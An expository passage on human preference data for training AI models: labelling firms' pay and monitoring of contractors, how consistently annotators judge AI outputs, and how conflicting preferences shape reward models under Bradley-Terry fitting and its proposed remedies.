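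Mercor's main rivals have published less. Scale AI has long supplied OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees. Surge AI, which recruits through the site Data Annotation Tech, specialises in RLHF and expert preference data, and advertises Supreme Court litigators and platinum-selling musicians. Only about half a dozen AI companies buy such data in bulk, through contracts worth tens of millions of dollars, so losing one customer matters. Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor had lost its work for Meta because of the breach.

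### Pay, surveillance and cancelled projects

Pay rates vary widely. Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, a little over five minutes of an attorney's time costs as much as Christiano and colleagues' 5,000 comparisons did in 2017. The copywriting job that first drew Katya to Mercor advertised $45 an hour, and thousands of people earned $21 an hour tagging the contents of Instagram videos for Meta. The Meta job involved labelling training data rather than giving feedback on AI outputs, but the same companies sell both services.

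High advertised rates are a poor guide to what most people earn. If Mercor's contractor payments for the first half of 2026 went to 30,000 people a week, each received an average of about $520 a week. This estimate is rough because the number of workers probably changed over the period, but it suggests that most of them work part-time or for far less than the top rates.

The work can also disappear without notice. Mercor paused Katya's first project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. In November 2025 Business Insider reported that Mercor had ended the Meta project, citing changes in its scope, and had then offered contractors similar work for lower pay. Workers told Dzieza that the new work was exactly the same job at $16 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. On Surge AI's site, workers sometimes learn they have lost their jobs only when they log in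 and find no tasks, which they call "the dash of death".

Mercor's contractors are monitored by Insightful, software that records what they do on their computers and times their work to the second. Mercor can deduct minutes that the software classes as unproductive. Chris, a television writer, saw colleagues disappear from the project after they admitted exceeding the target time, so he began switching the software off and working unpaid. In three class actions in the six months to March 2026, plaintiffs argued that Mercor controls its workers too much to treat them as independent contractors. A Mercor spokesperson replied that project work can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who had expected something like a full-time job.

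Dzieza's interviewees are a small group chosen by a journalist, so their accounts can't show how common each complaint is. But some of the problems they describe would affect the data as well as the workers. A rubric is supposed to set a consistent standard, which is hard when managers give contradictory instructions. When Chris's group asked for guidance, the reply was a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes with the words "Use your judgment". Unlike InstructGPT's annotators, contractors who don't know which company they are working for can't ask it what it wants.

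### Annotators who use AI to do the work

Data companies forbid contractors to use AI because they sell verified human expertise, but their staff described constantly struggling to screen out AI-written submissions. A retail expert told Dzieza that her job was to find requests for analytics dashboards that a model would get wrong, and that her target time per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She said she switched off Insightful, gave her prompt to Copilot and ChatGPT, and asked how to change it so that they couldn't answer it. She then had another chatbot check whether the result sounded AI-generated and, if so, make it sound more human.

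In her case the damage may have been small, because a request that the model can't handle is still useful to the developer, whoever wrote it. A rubric or golden output from a chatbot is a bigger problem, because the developer is paying for knowledge that its model lacks and may get only what a similar model can already produce. Repeated training on AI-generated data can also gradually degrade a model, an effect known as model collapse.

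Developers deliberately train on AI-generated data. Anthropic, for example, lists language models among the sources of synthetic data for Opus 5. When developers generate the data themselves, they know where it came from and can filter it accordingly. They lose that advantage when a contractor passes off a chatbot's work as human. If they use the contractor's labels to check how well an AI judge agrees with people, they may be comparing one AI model with another.

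### How much the spending proves

About $560 million of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from AI model developers. These companies have the best AI models and could use them to produce data at much lower cost, so their purchases are good evidence that they find human input worth buying. Foody claims that AI is only as useful as the human expertise behind it, but his company, Mercor, sells that expertise.

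A developer may buy human data because it is better than the alternative, or because it is available now and costs little compared with a failed training run. The spending therefore doesn't show that people are irreplaceable. Some of it also pays for things other than feedback, such as tagged videos and invented company documents.

Mercor itself is investing in a possible substitute for some of this work. In July 2026 it announced its purchase of Deeptune, a start-up that builds copies of business software in which AI agents can practise tasks. Qiezi notes that some researchers think such environments could replace human feedback in certain cases. Somebody still has to define what counts as completing the task, however. Mercor also expects model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, although their spending with Mercor could still rise if sales to other businesses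 grow faster.

Demand for a particular kind of expertise may not last, even if total spending keeps growing. One of Dzieza's interviewees, who has a master's degree in linguistics, had steady work writing rubrics for a year. Late in 2025 the models became harder to stump. They found the right papers for whatever obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about, and his output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one at best. The project ended, and when he looked for another, he found requests only for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers.

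## How consistent are people's judgements of AI outputs?

Two people who compare the same AI outputs often choose differently, and one person who compares them twice may choose differently the second time. Developers often report how much their annotators disagree with each other. They know much less about how consistent each annotator is, because measuring that means paying someone to answer the same question again.

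### How often two people agree

In OpenAI's work on summaries, Stiennon and colleagues found that two annotators picked the same summary 72% of the time, compared with 50% if they had guessed. The researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, although they had set the standard. Their agreement fell to about 65% when both summaries came from the same RLHF-trained model, and rose to about 80% when they compared a person's summary with one from a model trained only to imitate human-written ones.

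Ouyang and colleagues report similar figures for InstructGPT, with 72.6% agreement among the annotators who supplied training data and 77.3% among a second group whom OpenAI had not screened. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports only about 63% agreement, but between Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers rather than among the workers. Anthropic had largely let the workers decide what "helpful" meant, and had chosen them for the quality of their writing rather than for how often they agreed with others.

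People can also agree and be wrong. Anthropic's workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work, and when two people make that mistake, their judgements count as agreement. An agreement rate therefore can't reveal errors that most people share, such as preferring confident answers.

Agreement depends heavily on the task. In *RMB* (2024), a test set for reward models, student annotators agreed on 70% of comparisons for helpfulness and 86% for harmlessness. Nine annotators who rated 300 answers for *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) gave almost identical scores, with an average correlation of 0.97. When 468 crowd workers looked for problems in assistants' responses for *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), agreement between a typical worker's score and the average of the others was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

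### What 73% agreement means for a model

Disagreement limits how well any model can predict a single person's choice. Suppose that every comparison has a majority answer, and that each annotator independently picks it with the same probability $p$. Two annotators agree if both pick the majority answer or both pick the other one:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{0.46}}{2} \approx 0.84$$

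Without information about the individual annotator, a model can do no better than predict the majority answer every time, which is right about 84% of the time.

Real comparisons vary in difficulty, which lowers this limit. If everyone agreed on 46% of the pairs and chose at random on the other 54%, two people would still agree 73% of the time, but no model could predict more than 73% of the choices. The true limit lies between 73% and the earlier figure. InstructGPT's reward models, which correctly predicted about 72% of choices, could therefore have improved by at most about 12 percentage points.

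Stiennon and colleagues' data suggest that the higher limit is closer to the truth, at least for summaries. Using the majority choice of three annotators instead of one annotator's choice raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If $p$ were the same for every pair, agreement would have risen to about 78%. If the disagreements had all come from pairs on which people chose at random, voting would not have helped. OpenAI still usually collected one label per comparison, to get as many comparisons as possible.

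### When the same person answers twice

The calculation doesn't show why an annotator disagrees with the majority. The annotator may have different tastes, or may just have chosen differently that day. The direct way to check is to have the same annotator judge the same outputs again.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, slightly below the rate at which two different people agreed in OpenAI's studies. The tasks differ and only ten people took part, but the result suggests that a good part of the apparent disagreement between people could be each person's own inconsistency. Choices marked "slightly better" were less stable than those marked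 "much better".

People may judge similarity more consistently than quality. Annotators for *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) scored how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw some of the pairs again much later, in reverse order, their scores never changed by more than one point, though that is a generous margin on a five-point scale.

In the most detailed study of inconsistency, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues searched two existing datasets for cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing twice.

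One dataset was PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). It contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, held with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't display the number. The other was *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 Americans rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100.

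To find similar prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how close the lists were. A score of 1 means two texts match. They required a score of at least 0.9 for PRISM, but only 0.7 for PluriHarms, where nobody had rated the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if one person's two ratings differed by 15 points or more, which is about one standard deviation of the shifts in people's scores.

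By this measure, people were inconsistent on 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). Both figures include cases where a person had a good reason to give different scores.

PRISM participants could send the same message twice and get different answers, and rating those answers differently is no contradiction. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers. In 44 of those 65, the same model wrote both answers, which makes them the clearest contradictions. The two scores in these pairs differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues also report an inconsistency rate of 55% for a much wider pool of nearly 44,000 PRISM pairs, but many of those pairs are probably different models' answers to one message, which the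 participant was supposed to tell apart.

The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of those pairs, the researchers expected people to rate the two prompts differently, for example because one was about gaining the trust of children under 12 and the other was about teenagers. In the three pairs whose prompts they considered equivalent, a person's two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. In the other four pairs, people sometimes rated the clearly worse request as much less harmful. One person rated a story about children tormenting a cat at 100 and a more graphic version at 6.

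One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and others might disagree about some of them. Still, the 17% figure is better evidence of inconsistency than the 35.7% in the study's main results. It may not apply to simpler tasks or to trained annotators. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), ten experienced freelancers worked from reworded versions of the same instructions, and their agreement was 0.80, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

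### Answers without settled opinions

Psychologists and political scientists studied this behaviour long before people rated chatbots. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same survey question months apart, their answers on several political issues were so weakly related that they looked almost random. Many people seemed to answer without having an opinion. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and offering "I don't know" as an option can sharply change a survey's results.

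The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations come to mind, rather than recalling one they already have. One sign of this is that people may choose A over B but score B higher when they rate the two separately. AI developers collect both choices and ratings, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that people's preferences can conflict between types of feedback. People's responses also depend on wording, an effect known as framing. For example, they respond differently to a treatment with a 90% survival rate than to one with a 10% death rate, although the two descriptions mean the same thing.

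Ghafouri and colleagues used these ideas to sort the 44 clearest contradictions in PRISM into four types.

| Type | What lies behind the ratings | Example from one person | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real preference | The reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot, which depends on what the person notices | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | 14 |
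| Measurement artefact | A misread answer or a misunderstood task | A reply that only repeated the user's message, rated 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | A real view that isn't yet firm | A reply agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person, rated 63 and 85 | 1 |

A developer would want to treat these cases differently. Someone who prefers answer A in three situations out of four has a weak preference, which is reasonable to train a model on. A rating from someone with no preference carries no information about what people value. A rating that depends on the wording of a prompt can teach the model to respond to the wording.

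The counts are much less reliable than the distinctions. The share of non-attitudes (57%) is weak evidence about preference data in general, because there were only 44 cases and the researchers examined only people who had contradicted themselves. They also couldn't observe what anyone was thinking, so they sorted the cases by content. They classed all 18 contradictions about greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes because they could not think of a plausible reason to prefer one score to another. But PRISM showed several answers to an opening message side by side, so a plain greeting could have scored badly next to a warmer one.

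### Could it be inattention?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks and rate clear-cut items consistently, and that it varies with the content and wording of what people rate. This suggests that a few careless workers don't cause the whole problem. Inattention, the simplest explanation for the greeting scores, is still possible, because someone can pass an attention check and drag a slider carelessly an hour later. The team also found almost no connection between inconsistency and age, education, politics or psychological traits, so a developer couldn't easily screen for it when hiring.

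Collecting more judgements cancels out random errors only if the errors have no common direction, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the errors in PluriHarms do have one. To measure each annotator's consistency, they compared how much the ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. When the researchers drew groups of five from that half alone, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

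This result is hard to interpret because a single theme contains both mild and serious requests. An annotator who carefully distinguishes between them will give more varied ratings and may count as inconsistent. Filtering out these annotators could remove people who are lenient or discerning rather than unreliable. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering produces better reward models.

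They also accept that more elaborate statistical models could allow for unreliable annotators and difficult items. But they reply that no such model can recover a preference that never existed, and that developers have to find out which answers have no real preference behind them. They estimate that the basic check, repeating 5% of the items, would add $250 to a $5,000 job.

### Why annotators disagree

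In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why people disagree, using two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of answers. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, at least two annotators strongly preferred opposite answers.

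The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have more than one.

| What annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How long or detailed the answer should be | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| What an unclear request meant | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in a poem or a joke | 14% | 22% |
| How technical the answer should be | 10% | 10% |
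| Errors, and how much they mattered | 14% | 24% |
| Which of two refusals was better | 20% | 0% |
| Whether to refuse or comply | 5% | 4% |
| Caution on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Whether the model could do the task | 4% | 4% |

Most disagreements therefore didn't involve a mistake in either answer. One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and got answers of 356 and 53 words. Another told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server in the first person and the other displayed a command prompt, which are both reasonable ways to read the request.

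Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotator error, and that it is wrong to treat the minority's choice as noise, as is usually done. Reward models trained in the standard way favoured one answer about as strongly when people were divided as when they agreed. The evidence that errors cause only a minority of disagreements is good, although the researchers inferred the annotators' reasons and only moderately agreed with each other about them (about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement).

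Their evidence that people have stable individual tastes is weaker, because each annotator judged a pair only once. Someone who always prefers short answers looks the same as someone who happened to prefer one that time. If choices between chatbot answers are generally as unstable as those in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, some of the divergence would disappear or reverse if the same people answered again.

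### Differences between countries and groups

Kirk and colleagues designed PRISM to bring out lasting differences between people. They asked each participant to hold two conversations about something important to them, two about something controversial in their community and two on any topic they liked. They then ranked the 21 models by participants' ratings, first overall and then within different groups. Llama-7b fell seven places among participants in Asia, Mistral-7b rose seven places in Africa, and PaLM 2 fell four in the United States. Rankings also varied with the type of conversation. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in those with no set topic, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

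The regional results are only weak evidence of cultural differences. The order of the top ten models was unstable even in random samples of 100 people. Most regions included few countries, and people in different regions raised partly different subjects. Everyone spoke English and worked through the same crowdsourcing site, which probably made the groups more alike than the populations they came from. In a closer comparison, Kirk and colleagues found that people still preferred different answers when they asked similar questions. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked some version of "Does God exist?"

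PRISM gives stronger evidence that no single model suits everybody. In a sample chosen to match the US population, the most popular model came first only 45% of the time when people compared it with three others, where chance would give 25%. The population as a whole also tended to be less satisfied when groups of 100 American men picked the model than when representative groups of 100 did. Groups of 100 white Americans picked models that did well on average but left non-white participants worse off.

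Participants disagreed about how important it was for an AI model to share their values. On a scale from 0 to 100, their ratings averaged 54 and were spread widely on both sides. The average importance ratings for factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were between 86 and 89.

PluriHarms found that predictions of harm ratings were significantly more accurate when they were tailored to the individual than when they followed the consensus. Tailoring wouldn't help if the differences between people were only random variation, so at least some of the disagreement about harm must come from stable differences between them. Ghafouri and colleagues also found many contradictions in the PluriHarms data, however.

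### Error, ambiguity, changed minds and different values

An agreement rate combines several problems, and a remedy for one of them can make another worse.

Error is the easiest source of disagreement to deal with. An annotator misses a false statement or misreads the question, and would accept the correction if someone pointed it out. The researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other. This suggests that much of their earlier disagreement came from one of them overlooking something, though some may also have given way to a colleague. Giving annotators feedback and taking majority votes both help. Discarding data from workers with low agreement is less promising, and it didn't improve the reward model in OpenAI's project.

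When annotators disagree because a question is ambiguous, the question needs to be clearer. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each can apply their own meaning consistently, so repeating the question won't reveal the problem. A majority vote would only show which interpretation is more common. Developers can define the term, ask about accuracy and tone separately, or interview annotators about how they understood the task. If the user's request is itself unclear, annotators can't determine what the user meant, and the better response may be a clarifying question.

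People also change their minds, sometimes for good reasons. An annotator who has read 500 summaries may have learned to notice omissions, which would make the later judgements better than an average of the earlier and later ones. OpenAI watched for gradual shifts by including the same kind of comparison in most batches, and found little change. If an annotator is only wavering between two nearly equal answers, the developer can record the preference as weak or leave it out. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the "much better" choices for testing models. But Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence choices still improved their reward model, though less than confident ones did.

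People can read carefully, understand the question, think it over and still disagree because their values differ. How a developer should treat that disagreement depends on why it is asking. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between annotators who extend the developer's own judgement, annotators who provide evidence about facts, and annotators who have the authority to decide. If OpenAI hires someone to apply its standard for summaries, a choice that departs from the standard is a mistake, whatever values led to it. If a developer asks members of the public how a chatbot should discuss abortion because the decision is partly theirs, a minority answer is a vote rather than an error, and training annotators better or asking more people won't change that.

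## What do contradictory preferences do to a model trained on them?

A reward model gives each answer a single score, even when annotators contradict themselves or each other. Random mistakes mostly shrink the differences between scores without changing the ranking. Lasting differences between groups of people can change which answer ranks first. Some combinations of preferences don't fit any set of scores.

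### Random mistakes

Suppose that 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B, but that annotators click on the wrong answer in 20% of comparisons, at random. The dataset then shows A winning 74% of the time:

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 90% preference means a score gap of 2.2, and a 74% preference means a gap of about 1.05. The mistakes cut the gap by about half, but A still scores higher. If the error rate is the same for every pair, the ranking stays the same, because mistakes pull every win rate towards 50% by the same proportion.

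More data makes the 74% more precise but doesn't restore the gap. Extra comparisons do help with close calls. With 20% mistakes, a true preference of 60% shows up as 56%, and telling that apart from an even split takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons as it would without mistakes. With 40% mistakes, it takes 25 times as many.

Mistakes also shrink the reward gap more for strong preferences than for weak ones. At a 20% error rate, the gap can't exceed 1.39, even if everyone prefers A. A developer can make up for smaller gaps by weakening the drift penalty in RLHF, but that doesn't restore their correct proportions.

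The error rate probably isn't the same for every pair. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. Uneven errors can change a ranking. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 86% of the time and A to C 90% of the time. These rates fit a single set of scores that ranks A first. If annotators get 40% of the A–C comparisons wrong and no others, A's win rate against C falls to 58%. A still beats both B and C, but its average win rate is 59% and B's is 63%, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B first.

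Experiments that deliberately corrupt preference data mostly show a gradual decline in performance. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, swapped the winner and loser in 20% or 40% of the comparisons in two public datasets. They trained reward models on this data and had each one pick the best of 20 answers from a language model. GPT-5 then compared the pick with the language model's ordinary answer. For summaries, picks by a reward model built on Llama-3.2-3B won 79% of the time with the original data, 76% with 20% of labels swapped and 69% with 40% swapped. A smaller reward model trained on dialogues fell from 63% to 56% and then to 44%, at which point its picks were worse than no selection. The original datasets already contained mistakes, so the true error rates were higher than 20% and 40%.

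*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random choices instead. Accuracy on RewardBench, a test of how often reward models choose the better answer, was 84% with no random labels, 80% with a quarter random, 76% with half random and 53%, close to chance, with all random. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) cites a worse result from a study by Gao, Alon and Metzler, in which a 10% increase in swapped labels could reduce a model's win rate by 30%. The damage evidently depends a great deal on the model, the data and the training method.

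### Two groups that want different things

Suppose now that nobody makes mistakes, and that 60% of annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C, from best to worst, while the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Answer B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Answer C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

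A majority prefers A to B and A to C. But a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the same number of comparisons for each pair scores B at 0.31, A at 0 and C at −1.24. It predicts that 58% of people would choose B over A, when only 40% did.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof of why this happens. When the loss is as low as it can be, a small change to any one score no longer reduces it. For each answer $i$, this requires

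$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} P(i \succ j)$$

The left side adds up the answer's predicted win rates against its rivals, and the right side adds up its actual win rates. The model can therefore get individual pairs wrong as long as each answer's average comes out right. B's predicted win rates are 58% against A and 82% against C, which average 70%, the same as in the data. Since an answer's predicted average rises with its score, the scores must rank the answers by average win rate. Voting theorists call this way of ranking the Borda count.

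*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved the result for hidden context, its term for anything that affects a person's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, mood or reading of the instructions. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

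They also found that the ranking is harmless if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, because the scores then rank answers by average satisfaction, apart from some unusual distributions. Problems arise when an answer matters much more to some people than to others. Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are US grants for low-income students. RLHF would teach the chatbot to mention the grants less, which would greatly harm the minority who need them.

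B may be the right winner in the 60–40 split, since everyone ranks B first or second, while 40% rank A last. Suppose the majority rates A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, and the minority rates B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. Average satisfaction is then 0.94 for B and 0.60 for A. But if the majority rates B at only 0.1, B's average falls to 0.46, below A's. Each person's ranking is the same in both cases, so the comparisons are the same too. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average satisfaction from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

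A stronger objection to the Borda count is that it depends on details nobody meant to matter:

- If the developer collects more than twice as many A–B comparisons as comparisons of each other pair, A comes first.
- If the dataset includes three paraphrases of A, A's average becomes 54% and B's becomes 52%, although nobody has changed their mind. Language models produce many near-duplicates, so this can easily happen.
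- If the majority falsely reports that it prefers C to B, B's average drops to 40% and A wins. Annotators who want to influence a model therefore have a reason to lie.
- If the developer takes a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores, A wins, because the ranking now follows the number of rivals an answer beats (the Copeland rule). Majority voting looks like a way to remove noise, but here it changes the winner.

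Real reward models don't fully meet the theorem's assumptions. OpenAI usually collected one label per pair, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF then follows the majority on each pair. But that "majority" is one person, and a reward model that learns from many similar pairs will still average over the people who labelled them. Real reward models also can't score every answer independently, because the same parameters produce all the scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can rank an answer below one that every annotator likes less. The proof doesn't show how often this happens.

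Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset provides some direct evidence of the problem in real data. Annotators chose the more helpful answer in some of its comparisons and the less harmful one in others, but a reward model trained on both isn't given the instruction behind each choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 4% of cases, compared with 52% for one trained only on the helpfulness data and 25% for one trained on both. Because the annotators had followed different instructions, the conflict in their choices doesn't necessarily mean that they made mistakes or disagreed about values.

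### A cycle that no scores can represent

Suppose three groups of equal size rank three answers, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a loop, known as a Condorcet cycle.

To match the majority's choices, A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A, which is impossible. Every answer wins half its comparisons on average, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either answer winning in every pair. Training a language model on those scores would not favor any of the answers. In a real dataset, small chance differences in sampling would determine which answer scored highest.

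*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that a reward model can match all the majority choices only if they contain no cycle. Cycles are hard to avoid when there are many possible answers. If three people rank three answers at random, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. 300 answers can be split into 100 separate sets of three, and the chance that at least one set forms a cycle is over 99%. Real people agree far more than random rankings do, so these figures overstate the problem. A cycle among mediocre answers matters little if one good answer beats them all.

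### How much satisfaction RLHF can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how far RLHF can fall short of the best achievable average satisfaction. In their analysis, each user $i$ has a satisfaction $u_i$ between 0 and 1 for every answer and chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P_i(x \succ y) = \sigma\big(k\,(u_i(x) - u_i(y))\big)$$

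The number $k$ sets how reliably people choose the answer that satisfies them more. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average satisfaction to the average satisfaction the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means users could, in the worst case, have been twice as satisfied on average.

If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

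$$D = \frac{k}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-k}}{1 - e^{-k}}$$

when there are many possible answers, even with unlimited users. To see why, let $k$ be 5. Suppose 4.8% of users rate answer A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the remaining 95.2% rate A at 0 and everything else at 0.02. The minority cares 50 times as much, but because the logistic curve flattens out, its choices lean only about 20 times as far from 50–50. The two groups cancel out, and every pair of answers splits the vote evenly. The data contain no sign that A is special, although it gives 2.5 times as much average satisfaction as any other answer.

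Without a drift penalty, RLHF's distortion is higher than $D$ but no higher than $D^2$:

| $k$ | How often a user picks an answer rated 1 over one rated 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee ($D$) | Upper limit for RLHF ($D^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 90% | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

Requiring the model to stay close to a reference model, as developers do in practice, can greatly increase the distortion. Suppose most comparisons involve answer C, which the reference model almost never gives. The reward model fits the comparisons with C well but may get the rarer choice between A and B wrong. The language model can't move far enough from the reference model to give C often, so it has to choose between A and B using the unreliable scores. The distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with $k$, and it can have no upper limit if the developer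 doesn't choose the two answers in each pair independently. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

These are worst cases, so they don't show how much satisfaction a typical chatbot loses. The loss can also be small even when the ratio is large. In the example with $k$ at 5, average satisfaction is 0.048 with the best answer and 0.019 with any other, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The exponential result depends on a mismatch between the answers people compare and those the reference model gives, and Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the two match.

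### Remedies and what they cost

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to standard RLHF to address different problems, and these methods don't all produce the same winner in the 60–40 split.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Winner in the 60–40 split | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-robust loss | Random mistakes | A, if set to expect 40% mistakes | Can treat a minority as an error |
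| Weighting annotators | Some annotators are less reliable | A | Needs annotators' identities and a reliable majority |
| Predicting a range of scores | Hidden differences between people | B, if the developer is cautious | Penalises answers that divide people |
| Nash learning | Cycles and lost satisfaction | A | Harder training; may give random answers |
| Personalised models | Groups with different tastes | A for the majority, B for the minority | Needs data about each user |
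| Explicit voting rule | Unintended ways of combining votes | Depends on the rule | Somebody has to choose the rule |

#### Treating disagreement as error

The ordinary loss pushes hardest on labels that contradict the reward model's current scores, and these are often the mistakes. Wang and colleagues replace it with

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{\Delta} + a}{e^{\Delta} + 1}, \qquad a = \frac{\eta}{1 - \eta}$$

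where $\Delta$ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, and $\eta$ is the share of labels the developer expects to be wrong. With $\eta$ at zero this is the ordinary loss. With $\eta$ at 20%, the loss for a single comparison can't exceed 1.39, so a label that strongly contradicts the scores has almost no pull.

In the test on summaries with 40% of labels swapped, the new loss raised the Llama reward model's win rate from 69% to 78%. With the original labels, the rate rose from 79% to 83%. The gains were larger for DPO, whose average win rate over two datasets and three levels of swapping rose from 71% to 86%. GPT-5 did all the judging, so human judges might see a smaller or larger improvement.

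Developers don't know the true error rate, so they have to set $\eta$ by trying different values. Wang and colleagues prove that setting it too high is safe, but only if each pair has one answer that everyone would choose if they made no mistakes. In the 60–40 split, a developer who sets $\eta$ at 40% gets a reward model that ranks A first and treats the minority's preference for B over A as a mistake. *When Human Preferences Flip* proposes a loss that lets the chance of a mistake vary between comparisons, which is more realistic, but it also assumes that each comparison has a correct label.

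Another approach is to estimate how reliable each annotator is. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) gives each annotator a trust value, which multiplies the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula. During training, the value rises for annotators who agree with the learned scores and moves towards zero for those whose choices look random. It becomes negative for those who consistently disagree with the scores, so the method can learn from their choices by reversing them.

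Reversing every score and every trust value fits the data equally well, so the method can identify the right direction only if most annotators are reliable. When they were, it did so in about 99% of simulated tests. It also outperformed standard training on four simulated control tasks with unreliable or hostile annotators, but the team didn't test it on language models. In the 60–40 split, it would give the minority negative trust values, treating people with different tastes as hostile.

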